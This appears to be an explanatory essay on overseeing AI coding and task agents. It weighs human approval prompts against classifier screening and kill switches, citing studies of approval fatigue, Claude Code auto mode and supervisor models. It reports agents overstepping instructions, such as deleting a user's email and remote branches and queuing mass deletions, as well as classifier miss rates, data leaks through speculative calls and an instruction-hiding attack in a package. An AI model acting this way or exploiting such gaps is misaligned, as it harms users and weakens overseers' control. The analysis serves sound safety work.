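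There is also evidence against the confidence threshold beyond the simulation. The system measures confidence by how closely a new request resembles an old one, so a wrong prediction can score high when two requests are nearly identical, such as "Delete the March report" and "Delete the May report". When Song and colleagues replayed requests based on a public benchmark, some wrong predictions scored as high as 0.9995 out of 1, and a threshold of 0.9 still let through 33 to 60 percent of the wrong ones. Agentao's example of a support desk uses a similar rule, letting the agent send a reply to a customer if the call's stated confidence is at least 0.9. Stated confidence is a different measure, so the replay result does not directly apply to it, but a developer would need some evidence that it separates right actions from wrong ones.

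Song and colleagues also reject idempotence, a common test of whether an operation is safe to repeat. An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Deleting a file is idempotent, but if the system deletes the wrong file, the user has still lost it.

Speculative calls can have irreversible effects even when they are limited to read-only tools. Mohammadi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks about the penalty for ending a lease early. The agent searches for tenancy law, which it needs, and speculatively looks up free apartments, eviction law and interest rates on personal loans. The companies that receive those searches can infer that the user may be facing eviction and short of money, although the user said neither. In their tests, the agents abandoned 82 to 89 percent of speculative calls.

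To measure the leak, Mohammadi and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 guess a sensitive fact about the user from the calls an outsider would see. On 30 hand-written tasks, it was right 44 percent of the time without speculation and 97 percent with it. Allowing only read-only tools left the figure at 97 percent. Rewriting sensitive searches in general terms before sending them reduced it to 53 percent, and using an internal substitute for the outside service reduced it to 42 percent. Cleaning up the record afterwards made no difference, because a search can't be taken back once it is sent. A user who sees only the search the agent used may never learn that the others were sent.

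## First view: a person approves consequential actions before they run

Queues, background jobs and batches make it harder to stop an action that has already started, so supporters of approval prefer that a person agree to an action before it starts.

Their best argument is that an action that needs approval waits when nobody answers. A stop button doesn't help someone who presses it too late, and a veto window can expire before anyone objects. If the harness had required approval for each deletion of Summer Yue's email, the queue would not have mattered, because the first deletion would have waited for her approval.

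*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people have to judge an agent's actions while it works. Reviewing the finished output misses errors, including serious or irreversible ones. Testing before release can't catch all of these, because agents choose their own steps and nobody can list every sequence they might try. This is a good argument for some check during the run, though a person need not do the checking.

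Some evidence suggests that people like to be asked. *Teammates Instead of Tools* studied people working with drones. Participants performed better and reported less stress and workload when the system needed their consent or let them veto its actions than when it offered advice or no help. Stress was slightly higher with the veto than with consent, and one participant said they would "rather confirm first".

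But an approval prompt only protects users when they don't answer it, in which case the deletion doesn't run and they lose some time. A distracted user who clicks "approve" to get rid of the prompt has still authorised the deletion. Most of the evidence against approval concerns people who do answer.

### How an agent waits for an answer

In the simplest version, the harness prints the proposed call in the terminal and waits for the user to type yes or no. *Human in the Loop*, from the documentation for the agent framework Strands Agents, describes a version for users who are not at the terminal. When the model requests a tool that needs approval, the framework suspends the run and hands the request to the developer's application, which can show it on a web page or send it through a chat service. The application passes the answer back, and the run resumes, executing the call only if the person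 approved it. If the application saves the session state, the person can answer in a later request.

Developers can exempt harmless tools, such as one that reads files, from approval. They can also let users answer "trust", which approves the call and every later call to the same tool in that session. In the documentation's example, the agent asks to delete the log files in a temporary folder. If the user answers "trust", the agent could then, without asking again, delete anything else the tool can reach, though the user has reviewed only the first request. Developers can set a tool to always prompt, and deletion seems an obvious candidate.

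Suspending the run has a cost, because one risky call can hold up a lot of unrelated work. Pan and Hou (2026), in *Agent-First Tool APIs*, describe a non-blocking approval, which they built into a commercial system for managing work orders:

1. The system saves the tool's name, the parameters and a risk assessment, and sends the approver a request.
2. It tells the agent that the call is pending and gives an estimated wait.
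3. The agent does other tasks, tells the user about the delay or plans an alternative.
4. If the approver says yes, the system runs the call with the saved parameters. If the approver says no, the agent receives the reason.

Saving the parameters ensures that the tool runs exactly the call the approver saw, but the call's effects may have changed while the request was waiting. An approver who comes back after two hours might approve the deletion of a folder to which a colleague has since added files. A careful design would check the effects again after approval, or let old requests expire. It would also limit what the agent can do with other tools while a request is pending, since the agent might empty the same folder with a tool that needs no approval.

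### Which products ask by default

When Anthropic published *How we built Claude Code auto mode* in 2026, Claude Code still asked for the user's approval by default before running commands or changing files. Its terminal sessions now start in auto mode, where a classifier decides whether to approve actions in the user's place.

Applications that developers build on Anthropic's kit have a stricter default. According to Anthropic, they refuse any call that needs approval unless a rule, the developer's code or a person approves it. Reading files in the working folder needs no approval. Developers can also write "ask" rules, which require confirmation for a call even in the mode that otherwise skips permission checks. For agents that run with nobody present, a "don't ask" mode refuses every call that would otherwise prompt someone for approval.

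*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes two other companies' designs. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences. It requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and it declines some high-risk tasks. Amazon's Bedrock Agents offers a simple confirmation and a "return of control", which lets a person change the parameters or add information before the action runs. Strands Agents asks for approval only if the developer adds the approval feature, which then covers every tool the developer has not exempted.

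People still intervene often in most deployed agents. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems, 68 percent of which ran at most ten steps before a person intervened. Intervention includes more than approval, so the share of systems that use approval prompts may be smaller.

### What the 93 percent figure shows

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accept 93 percent of manual permission prompts, and it warns of "approval fatigue", where people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The acceptance rate alone can't establish fatigue, because most of the proposed actions may simply be fine. In each of the following invented cases, a user sees 1,000 prompts and accepts 930.

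| | Wrong actions proposed | Wrong actions refused | Harmless actions refused | Wrong actions approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive user | 70 | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| Less attentive user, worse agent | 100 | 70 | 0 | 30 |
| Inattentive user, better agent | 10 | 0 | 70 | 10 |

The user in the bottom row refuses 70 harmless actions, perhaps out of habit or taste, and misses every wrong one. This user's acceptance rate is the same as the attentive user's. To tell these users apart, a researcher has to know which actions were wrong.

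Some refusals in Claude Code seem to matter. To test its classifier, Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions, all from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. Anthropic accepts that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for users who check every action carefully, and does not recommend it as a replacement for careful review of high-stakes infrastructure.

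The 93 percent figure is a reason to expect fatigue, though it doesn't prove there was any. If most of the accepted actions were harmless, roughly nine in ten prompts were false alarms. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) note that in health care and systems monitoring, high false-alarm rates cause a "cry wolf" effect, in which people respond late to true alerts or not at all.

### Pilots who approved the wrong thing

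Aviation researchers were testing approval, which they called management by consent, long before language models existed. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight descent scenarios while responding to clearances (instructions from air traffic control). Every scenario contained a conflict that should have made the pilot refuse or intervene. The pilots often failed to detect it, especially under time pressure, and let the automation go ahead.

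The conflicts were of the two kinds that Olson and Sarter (1999) define in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*. In a goal conflict, the clearance itself is wrong, for example because it tells the pilot to descend to an altitude above the aircraft's current one. In an implementation conflict, the automation does more or less than the pilot expects, or carries out the task in an unexpected way. Pilots were particularly poor at detecting implementation conflicts, and missed them most often when the automation did more than they expected.

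Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, describes how some flight computers also delete the altitude restrictions stored for the approach when a pilot enters a different landing runway. Pilots often don't notice, because they check for the change they asked for and have no reason to look for another.

Users of coding agents face the same difficulty. In one incident from Anthropic's log, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work on a project) from a remote server. A user who wanted to delete branches only from their own computer could easily approve such a command, because only the location is wrong.

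Olson and Sarter attribute the failures to poor feedback from the automation and to pilots' difficulty predicting what it would do. Olson (1999), in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, found that high trust in air traffic control and, less intuitively, low trust in the automation also contributed to poor detection. The finding about low trust suggests that telling users to be suspicious of an agent may not be enough.

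Making it easier to accept a clearance also had a drawback. Olson describes a 1999 simulator study, apparently the same experiment, in which a system loaded clearances into the flight computer automatically. Pilots who used it knew less about the aircraft's current state and were less likely to notice an instruction to "descend" to a higher altitude. When the aircraft unexpectedly climbed, they intervened late or tried to fix an autopilot that was working correctly.

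The comparison with agents is imperfect because the pilots had an aircraft to fly and could not leave a clearance unanswered for an hour, whereas an approval prompt has no deadline. Time pressure should therefore be a smaller problem for users approving an agent's actions, although users also hurry when nothing forces them to.

### Approvers and planted errors

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people with no professional software background supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks. The other seven, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or permanently deleting an old timesheet, went beyond them. One group of 34 had to approve or refuse every action.

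This group approved 94 percent of the necessary actions and 40 percent (96 of 238) of the unrequested ones, which they should have stopped. The participants were clearly reading the prompts, or they would have approved both kinds about equally often. Their overall acceptance rate works out to about 73 percent, well below the rate for Claude Code, so a lower rate doesn't guarantee safety either.

Some of these approvals may have been deliberate choices rather than oversights. Thirty of the 34 people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome, and only seven let it announce their trip in a public post. But 12 approved permanently deleting the timesheet, which is harder to explain as a preference. People may have been less careful than usual because no real money or files were at stake, though the study took about 11 minutes, so they had little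 time to tire of prompts.

Programmers who review an agent's code also miss many errors. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six programming tasks each, with an agent that edited the code directly. In two of the tasks, the code contained an error that the automatic checks did not catch. Participants had to satisfy themselves that the code was right before moving on, so they gave a final sign-off rather than approving each edit beforehand.

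The participants resolved 28 of 71 silent defects. In 79 percent of the misses, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at four or five out of five. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Advanced programmers resolved 57 percent of their defects and beginners 17 percent, but there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

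In the study, alertness also seemed to fade quickly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task in which the agent's code visibly failed the checks, but one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second group had only six people, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty. A single uneventful task may be enough to undo the effect of a warning, and someone who accepts 93 percent of prompts has many such tasks.

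Interviews with 12 other regular users of AI are consistent with this. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Others described approving commands without examining them.

Participants resolved 28 percent of silent defects in the first half of the session and 51 percent in the second, after they had seen how their earlier solutions performed. Practice may account for some of the improvement. But people who approve an agent's actions rarely find out which approvals were mistakes, and a harness could show them.

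### Asking less often

The most common response to approval fatigue is to require approval for fewer actions. Microsoft told a US government consultation that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a human reviewer, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. In Pan and Hou's system, 20 of the 85 tools require approval. The system also raises the risk level of a call that affects more than ten items or cannot be undone. Over four weeks and 1,247 calls that changed something, it escalated 23 calls unnecessarily. This shows that a system can keep needless escalations rare, but Pan and Hou did not test whether the approvers made better decisions as a result.

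Yan tested this, with discouraging results. A second group of participants saw only the actions that a model had not already allowed. A third group set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| | Asked about every action | Model allows some actions | Standing rules |
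|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions approved when prompted | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Unrequested actions blocked in total | 60% | 54% | 40% |

The model passed all seven unrequested actions to the participants. They saw far fewer prompts than the first group but approved slightly more of these actions. The standing rules did worse. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most of the decisions for later, and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that came up. Setting the rules also took time, so people's total time on permissions was not reliably lower than in the first group.

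It is not clear why people with standing rules approved so much. The designs differed in several ways besides the number of prompts, and Yan recruited some of the standing-rules group after random assignment had ended. Fewer prompts may still help over weeks of use, as fatigue builds up, but an 11-minute study can't show that. Users' own impressions are a poor guide, because participants in all three groups reported a high degree of control.

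How much human review an agent needs also depends on more than its accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports a comparison of two systems that differed by only 0.3 percentage points in accuracy when working alone. To reach a reliability target of 76 percent, the first needed people to review 39 percent of its work, and the second needed 30 percent. The second presumably needed less review because its doubtful cases were easier to tell apart from its sound ones.

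### Showing effects instead of commands

Shell commands are hard to judge for people who don't write them, so some designers show the user what the action would do. In Pan and Hou's system, some tools can do a dry run first and return a summary of what would change.

*AgentClick* (Zhuang, Xing and Zhang, 2026) describes a browser interface with a different review screen for each kind of action. For an email, the user sees the draft and can rewrite one paragraph before it goes out. For a code change, the screen shows the command, an explanation, the affected files and the changed lines, and the user can approve only some of the changes. Editing or partly approving a proposal is more useful than accepting or rejecting it whole when most of it is right. The paper illustrates the interface with three walkthroughs but does not compare it with ordinary prompts in a controlled study.

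AgentClick also has a weakness as a safeguard, because it relies on the agent to follow written instructions to submit its proposals for review. This lets the interface work with many agents without changes to their code, but an agent that loses or ignores the instructions could act without asking, as Yue's did. Pan and Hou's system instead enforces approval in the software that runs the tools.

The evidence that clearer prompts lead to better decisions is weak. Yan's prompts already described each action in plain language, including the recipient or the amount of money, and people still approved 40 percent of the unrequested actions. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. When participants had an ordinary log of the agent's steps, they missed small errors that had a large effect on the result. A new interface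 that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped participants find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. An approval prompt could become more dangerous if it made people more confident without making them more accurate.

A bad display can hide an error. Olson cites a simulator study in which nearly 25 percent of the pilots who opened the page they needed still missed the error, because the page was full of similar-looking numbers.

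Attackers can also target the summaries that approvers read. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to wear approvers out or show them harmless-looking summaries. Producing the summary from a dry run of the tool is therefore safer than letting the agent describe its own action.

### Approving a plan, then the exceptions

A user can also approve the whole plan once and then review only departures from it. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent explores the project and proposes a plan before making changes. If it tries to edit the project's files while planning, a person or the developer's code decides whether to allow the edit.

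AgentClick shows a plan as a series of cards, one for each step, which the user can edit, reorder or remove. In one walkthrough, Claude Code was planning to train an image-recognition model. The terminal prompted the user to choose a software framework without showing the later steps. On the cards, the user could see the whole process and added two requirements before it started, including saving the model's progress at regular intervals.

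None of the controlled studies discussed here has shown that people catch more errors this way, and Olson and Sarter's results suggest where it may fail. A plan lists what the agent intends to do, so reviewing it should help with goal conflicts, such as a step that deletes the wrong folder. The pilots had more trouble with implementation conflicts, where the goal was acceptable but the automation did more than they expected. A user who approves the step "remove old drafts" cannot know that the agent will later count a signed contract as a draft.

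Requiring the user to approve exceptions is supposed to catch this, but the harness first has to detect an exception. If the plan lists ten files by name, ordinary code can allow those ten deletions and prompt the user before an eleventh. If the plan only mentions old drafts, a person or a model has to judge whether each file qualifies. A plan specific enough for code to check takes longer to read, but the user reads it once, before anything has happened.

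## Second view: the agent runs, software screens its actions and a person can interrupt

Supporters of the second view agree that people approve too much, and conclude that nobody should have to judge every action. The agent keeps working, software checks its riskier actions before they run, and a person steps in when something goes wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes the aim as "being in a position to intervene when it matters". Anthropic also opposes rules requiring people to approve every action, because they would add friction without necessarily making agents safer. The company sells such an agent and gains from fewer approval prompts, so its evidence needs a close look.

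The two safeguards cover different failures. Software can block an action that would finish before a person could react, such as a script that deletes ten files in under a second. A person can stop a mistake that the software does not detect, if the action is slow enough and the stop command gets through. Neither safeguard stops a fast, irreversible action that the software does not detect.

### How people supervise Claude Code

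Anthropic studied data from late 2025 and early 2026. In Claude Code, its researchers could follow whole sessions. On its API, the service through which other companies build agents on Claude, they took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls but could not group them into sessions. To protect privacy, they had Claude classify the conversations instead of reading them themselves.

Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full auto-approval in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent among people with around ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to monitoring the agent and stepping in when needed.

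Other explanations are possible. A user who refuses a call at a prompt has no need to interrupt it, so someone who turns the prompts off may interrupt more often without watching any more closely. Anthropic notes that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, and that the default settings at the time pushed new users towards approval. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by February was an unusually heavy user and may have worked this way from the start.

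The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, short enough to watch from beginning to end. But the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September to over 45 minutes in early January, then fell somewhat. Few people are likely to watch a 45-minute turn closely.

Human involvement seems to decrease as tasks become more complex. On the API, Claude identified some human involvement in 87 percent of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on the most complex. Both figures are upper bounds, because it sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. Anthropic attributes the decrease partly to the fact that approving each step becomes less feasible as the number of steps grows.

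Only 0.8 percent of the API calls appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That is still about 8,000 calls in the sample, and Claude judged them without seeing the customers' wider systems. The figure supports the first view as much as the second, because a harness that could recognise the irreversible calls could require approval for them and let the rest run without it.

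### Why people interrupt

The interruption rate does not measure how much harm people prevent. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason, and Anthropic lists the most common ones:

| Reason for interrupting | Share |
|---|---|
| To provide missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| Claude was slow, hanging or excessive | 17% |
| The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
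| The user wanted to take the next step personally | 7% |
| To change the requirements | 5% |

Some of the corrections, and some of the 32 percent that the list does not cover, may have stopped a harmful action. But much of the rise from 5 to 9 percent could come from people who were impatient or had forgotten to mention something.

*SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real users' sessions with several coding agents, found that users often interrupted just as the agent moved from planning to execution, before it had changed any code. Interrupting at that point is much like refusing a plan, and the user does not yet have to stop an action before it finishes.

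Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published in August, gives newer figures but no new interruption rate. It reports that users rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude showed them but only 3 percent of permission prompts, so people apparently do exercise judgement when the interface shows them something worth evaluating.

The same article shows that many users had already abandoned approval. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed, and 62 percent of users had at some point used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. This is probably the best practical argument for the second view, because for many people the realistic alternative to screening by software was no screening.

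### Auto mode step by step

Claude Code's auto mode puts a classifier where the human approver used to be. Anthropic describes the path of a tool call:

1. The harness checks its list of safe tools and the user's own rules. Tools that cannot change anything, such as those that read or search files, run at once. Auto mode suspends any user rule broad enough to permit arbitrary code.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run at once, because the user can review them through version control.
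3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project. Its first stage gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to lean towards blocking.
4. If the first stage objects, a second stage reasons through the same information and makes the final decision.
5. If the classifier blocks the call, the agent receives the refusal with an instruction to find a safer path and not to work around the block.
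6. After three blocked calls in a row, or 20 in one session, the harness stops the agent and turns to the user. If the session has no user to ask, the harness ends the process.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. The agent therefore cannot use its explanations to persuade the classifier to approve an action, and text from a malicious web page cannot reach the classifier directly. In Anthropic's tests, adding the omitted text made the classifier worse at catching agents that overstepped their instructions.

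The classifier checks whether the user authorised the particular action, which is a stricter test than whether the action serves the user's goal. A request to "clean up my branches" does not authorise deleting a batch of them. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks the job with the closest name, the classifier should block the cancellation, because the job might be someone else's.

Screening also restores a check on batches of actions. When the agent writes and runs a script, the classifier evaluates what the script would do, and it treats a chain of shell commands as one action. Most people would take longer than the classifier to read a loop that deletes ten files, but the classifier can only allow or block the whole script.

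### How many dangerous actions auto mode misses

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions:

| Error | Test set | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked | 10,000 real tool calls by employees | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions allowed | 52 real cases of an agent overstepping | 6.6% | 17% |
| Dangerous actions allowed | 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

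The 17 percent miss rate represents about nine of the 52 actions. With so few cases, a 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 9 to 30 percent. Misses are common enough to matter, but the true rate could be one in ten or one in four. The set also leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, and the classifier may do better or worse on those.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a user said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change), and the classifier took this as permission to force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. A person can make the same mistake, but the user at least knows what they meant.

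The second stage cuts wrongly blocked actions by a factor of about 20 but lets through more than twice as many dangerous ones. Anthropic could instead have sent the user every call on which the stages disagree. That would catch about five more of the 52 dangerous actions but produce around eight prompts for every 100 harmless calls, and nearly all the prompts would be false alarms.

After the safety company Apollo Research attacked the classifier with synthetic examples, Anthropic gave it more context, such as whether a code repository is public. According to Anthropic, the miss rate on those attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent. The August article does not update the 17 percent figure.

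Auto mode did much worse in a test on deliberately ambiguous requests. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a study of 128 scenarios in running and deploying software, in which auto mode missed 81 percent of the actions it should have stopped. Many of these were edits inside the project folder, which skip the classifier at step 2 even though a file there can control something outside the folder, such as a server's settings. This is a second-hand account, and unclear requests are the hardest case for a classifier that looks for consent, so the figure is not a reliable estimate for ordinary use. The misses do show that the "safe" shortcuts need testing as well as the classifier.

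Clear requests can go wrong too. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two commands that auto mode allowed because they were exactly what the user had asked for. One ran a deployment tool that also replaced a source file with a comment, and the other ran a database update that also dropped three tables. These are implementation conflicts, like those the pilots in Olson and Sarter's study missed.

The paper's own system first runs the command in a sandbox and gives a reviewing model a short report of what changed. The system blocked both commands, and the agent then found a safe way to do each task. The median decision took 3.2 seconds, about the same as for a reviewer without the report. This delay is minor for one deployment but would add up over hundreds of calls, which is why auto mode lets most calls skip review.

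### Auto mode compared with human reviewers

A 17 percent miss rate should be compared with how often people miss dangerous actions. For the August article, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which could not run. Only 143 of the testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent.

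Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers refused only six that auto mode allowed. Adding a human reviewer after the classifier would therefore have helped very little, catching about one in 20 of the 116 commands the classifier missed.

The testers were working on somebody else's project and had nothing to lose, so they may have clicked through prompts more readily than they would at home. Yan's participants, who were supervising personal tasks, refused 60 percent of the unrequested actions they saw. The dangerous command was also unrelated to what the testers had asked for, which probably made it easier for a classifier that checks consent to catch. The study measured how people answer prompts, not whether someone watching an agent would press stop in time, so there is still no direct evidence for the second view's assumption that a person can interrupt.

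Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged, 6.3 percent of the manually approved ones contained serious harm that the user did not explicitly request, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and people who approve manually may be doing riskier work. The safety systems may also flag the two kinds of session at different rates.

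Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts but points out that 11 percent of the dangerous commands still got through. He wants more independent confirmation, particularly for attacks in which someone hides instructions in material the agent reads. In his example, a software package includes instructions to fetch some model files before running the tests, and the program that fetches them steals the user's data. The command looks like routine set-up, so he doubts that any version of auto mode could stop it.

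### Cursor's Auto-review

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, has a similar system that is on by default for new users. Gomes and McPeak explain in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that the system's classifier can open files in the project before deciding. This helps with a command such as "python script.py", whose safety depends on what the script contains. As in auto mode, a blocked agent gets an explanation and can try another way.

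Auto-review blocks about 4 percent of the actions it reviews, and users are interrupted at least once in about 7 percent of chats. Some business customers had previously seen about 40 percent of their actions blocked. The 4 percent includes actions that the classifier was right to block, so it is not comparable with Anthropic's 0.4 percent.

Gomes and McPeak tested the classifier on 6,122 labelled examples from employees' sessions and on synthetic dangerous cases, but they don't report how often it missed dangerous actions. Their figures show that Auto-review rarely interrupts people, but this isn't evidence of safety, because a classifier that approved everything would interrupt even less. They also looked for cases where repeated runs gave different answers, for example six approvals and four blocks, and tightened the policy to reduce them. Inconsistency is a safety problem as well as a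 nuisance, because an agent that retries a blocked action may get it approved.

### When a reviewing model should step in

Two experiments from late 2026 tested whether stepping in during an agent's run improves the result. Both used a model as the supervisor, so they are relevant to software screening rather than to interruption by a person.

In ordinary use, people tend to review the calls that already look risky, which makes reviewed and unreviewed calls hard to compare. Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Intervene*, solved this by randomising. Each time an agent proposed a tool call, a virtual coin toss decided whether the call ran directly or went first to a reviewer, GPT-6 Luna. The reviewer could approve the call, replace it or, in the customer-service tests, suggest a question for the customer. The run then continued to the next call and the next coin toss. They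 defined the effect of a review as

expected result if this call gets a review − expected result if it runs directly,

given the same history up to that point and with later calls still left to chance.

Two small agents, GPT-5 nano and Claude Haiku 5.5, each attempted 2,280 tasks on a simulated customer-service desk. Reviewing GPT-5 nano's calls improved its success rate. The benefit was clear for cancelling orders and changing items, but uncertain for changing payments. Reviewing Claude Haiku 5.5's read-only calls had an effect close to zero on average, although reviewing its account look-ups helped.

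For GPT-5 nano, reviewing some read-only calls also helped, including the calls that identified the customer. This complicates the usual rule of checking only the actions that change something. An agent that looks up the wrong customer may later cancel the wrong order, and a reviewer who sees only the cancellation is less likely to notice the mistake.

In a simulated phone environment, reviewing calls to the tool that builds timestamps raised the score by 6.9 points, with a confidence interval from 1.2 to 12.6. For the wider group of time and calculation tools, the gain was 1.8 points and the interval included zero. Sawarni and colleagues examined 49 groups of calls in this environment without correcting for the number of comparisons. Even if review had no effect, two or three groups would be expected to look significant by chance, so they recommend confirming promising targets in separate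 trials. They report average effects, in which repairs offset damage, so the results do not show how many successful runs review spoiled.

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, measured that damage more directly. Their agents handled refunds, product recalls and stock records for a simulated online shop. Five supervising models monitored 87 recorded runs, 62 heading for failure and 25 for success. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, the supervisor could let the action proceed or replace it with one other action. It could intervene only once per run and had no information about how the run would end.

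After an intervention, the researchers restored the simulation to that moment and let the original agent continue five times with the replacement action and five times with its own. They then calculated the difference in success rates. The runs with the agent's own action are a necessary control because agents sometimes recover by themselves.

| Supervisor | Failing runs with an intervention | Change in success, failing runs | Succeeding runs with an intervention | Change in success, succeeding runs |
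|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 of 62 | +45.5 points | 2 of 25 | +0.8 points |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 of 62 | +43.5 | 3 of 25 | +0.8 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 of 62 | +35.5 | 1 of 25 | 0.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62 of 62 | +32.9 | 8 of 25 | +0.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 of 62 | +30.6 | 3 of 25 | 0.0 |

Needless interventions did not reduce success on average. The gain of 0.8 points is effectively zero, since it amounts to one extra success in 125 continuations. In most of these false alarms, the supervisor issued a refund or sent an email in place of the agent's own, and the agent still finished the task. Interrupting a long software build or a half-finished database change could do more harm.

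The supervisors intervened in nearly every failing run but repaired fewer than half, so recognising trouble was easier than fixing it with one action. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the better models at diagnosing the same failures afterwards, gaining 45.2 points, but it gained only 30.6 points live. It tended to step in early and make the agent read something, so the agent could still repeat its mistake later. A developer choosing a supervisor should therefore test it on live runs rather than on its explanations of past failures.

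About 70 percent of the runs in this experiment were going to fail, far more than in most products. If only five runs in 100 were going to fail, a supervisor with GPT-6 Luna's false-alarm rate would intervene in those five and in about 30 runs that were going well. That may be acceptable when the supervisor only adjusts an action, but it would be tiresome if each intervention were sent to a person.

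In the control, Canale and Soulis restarted failed runs at a random step and repeated the agent's own action, and 28 percent succeeded. An agent that recovers after an intervention might therefore have recovered without it. In 10,554 runs of coding agents with automated interventions, *Wink* (2026) found that the agent recovered 91 percent of the time after a single intervention and 79 percent after several. A model judged the recoveries, and the figures do not show how many agents would have recovered without help.

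### When the software calls a person

In auto mode, Claude Code falls back to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in total, according to Anthropic, and only then does the user hear about a problem. Under this rule, a wrongly blocked call only requires a retry, but an agent also gets several attempts at a dangerous goal. If the classifier missed each attempt with a probability of 17 percent, independently of the others, there would be a 43 percent chance that at least one of three attempts ran before the user heard anything. This is only an illustration, because real attempts are not independent and the agent has instructions to look for something safer.

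The rule counts all blocks equally, regardless of severity. In one incident at Anthropic, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (units of running software) and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. The rule counts that block the same as a mistaken block on a harmless web request. Alerting the user immediately to the most destructive attempts would add few prompts and show them that the plan itself had gone wrong.

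The agent can also ask for help before the software blocks it. In Anthropic's February study, Claude stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks it also stopped more often than people interrupted it. It offered a choice between approaches in 35 percent of its stops and asked for approval or confirmation in 11 percent. The user gets these questions while there is still time to answer, but an agent that is confidently wrong will not ask them.

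### A stop that the agent cannot reach

The second view depends on a working way to stop the agent, however good the screening is. The companion report on agents to the 2026 Singapore Consensus makes interruptibility one of ten principles for managing them. Under this principle, people must be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and the agent must not be able to tamper with the means of doing so.

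The principle requires developers to build stop and override mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning loop, as privileges of the surrounding system. A typed request that the model has to read first, like Summer Yue's, would not qualify. The requirement also guards against a model that treats shutdown as an obstacle. Singapore's media and technology regulator applied the same idea to OpenClaw, recommending that kill switches run on a separate control system that the agent cannot alter. Huawei bars agents on its operating system from disabling the back key or the function that ends a process.

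Auto mode meets part of this requirement. The harness enforces each block without relying on the model to comply, and the stop key also works through the harness. But the agent decides what to do after a block, and it may already have started work that the harness no longer controls.

The Consensus also asks developers to provide responses between allowing an action and shutting the agent down. People should be able to slow, pause or isolate the agent, or redirect it without abandoning the whole task. The Consensus asks organisations that deploy agents to set the thresholds for these responses according to how serious the problem is. Auto mode counts blocked actions without weighing how serious each one is.

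The "at any point" standard is hard to meet for background work because MCP servers may carry on after a request to cancel. A harness could have a perfect stop button and still not meet it. The Consensus assigns the duty to reverse an agent's effects to whoever controls the environment where it runs, which may be the company deploying the agent, the platform provider or both. If the agent acts on another company's server, the user may depend on a company they have never dealt with.

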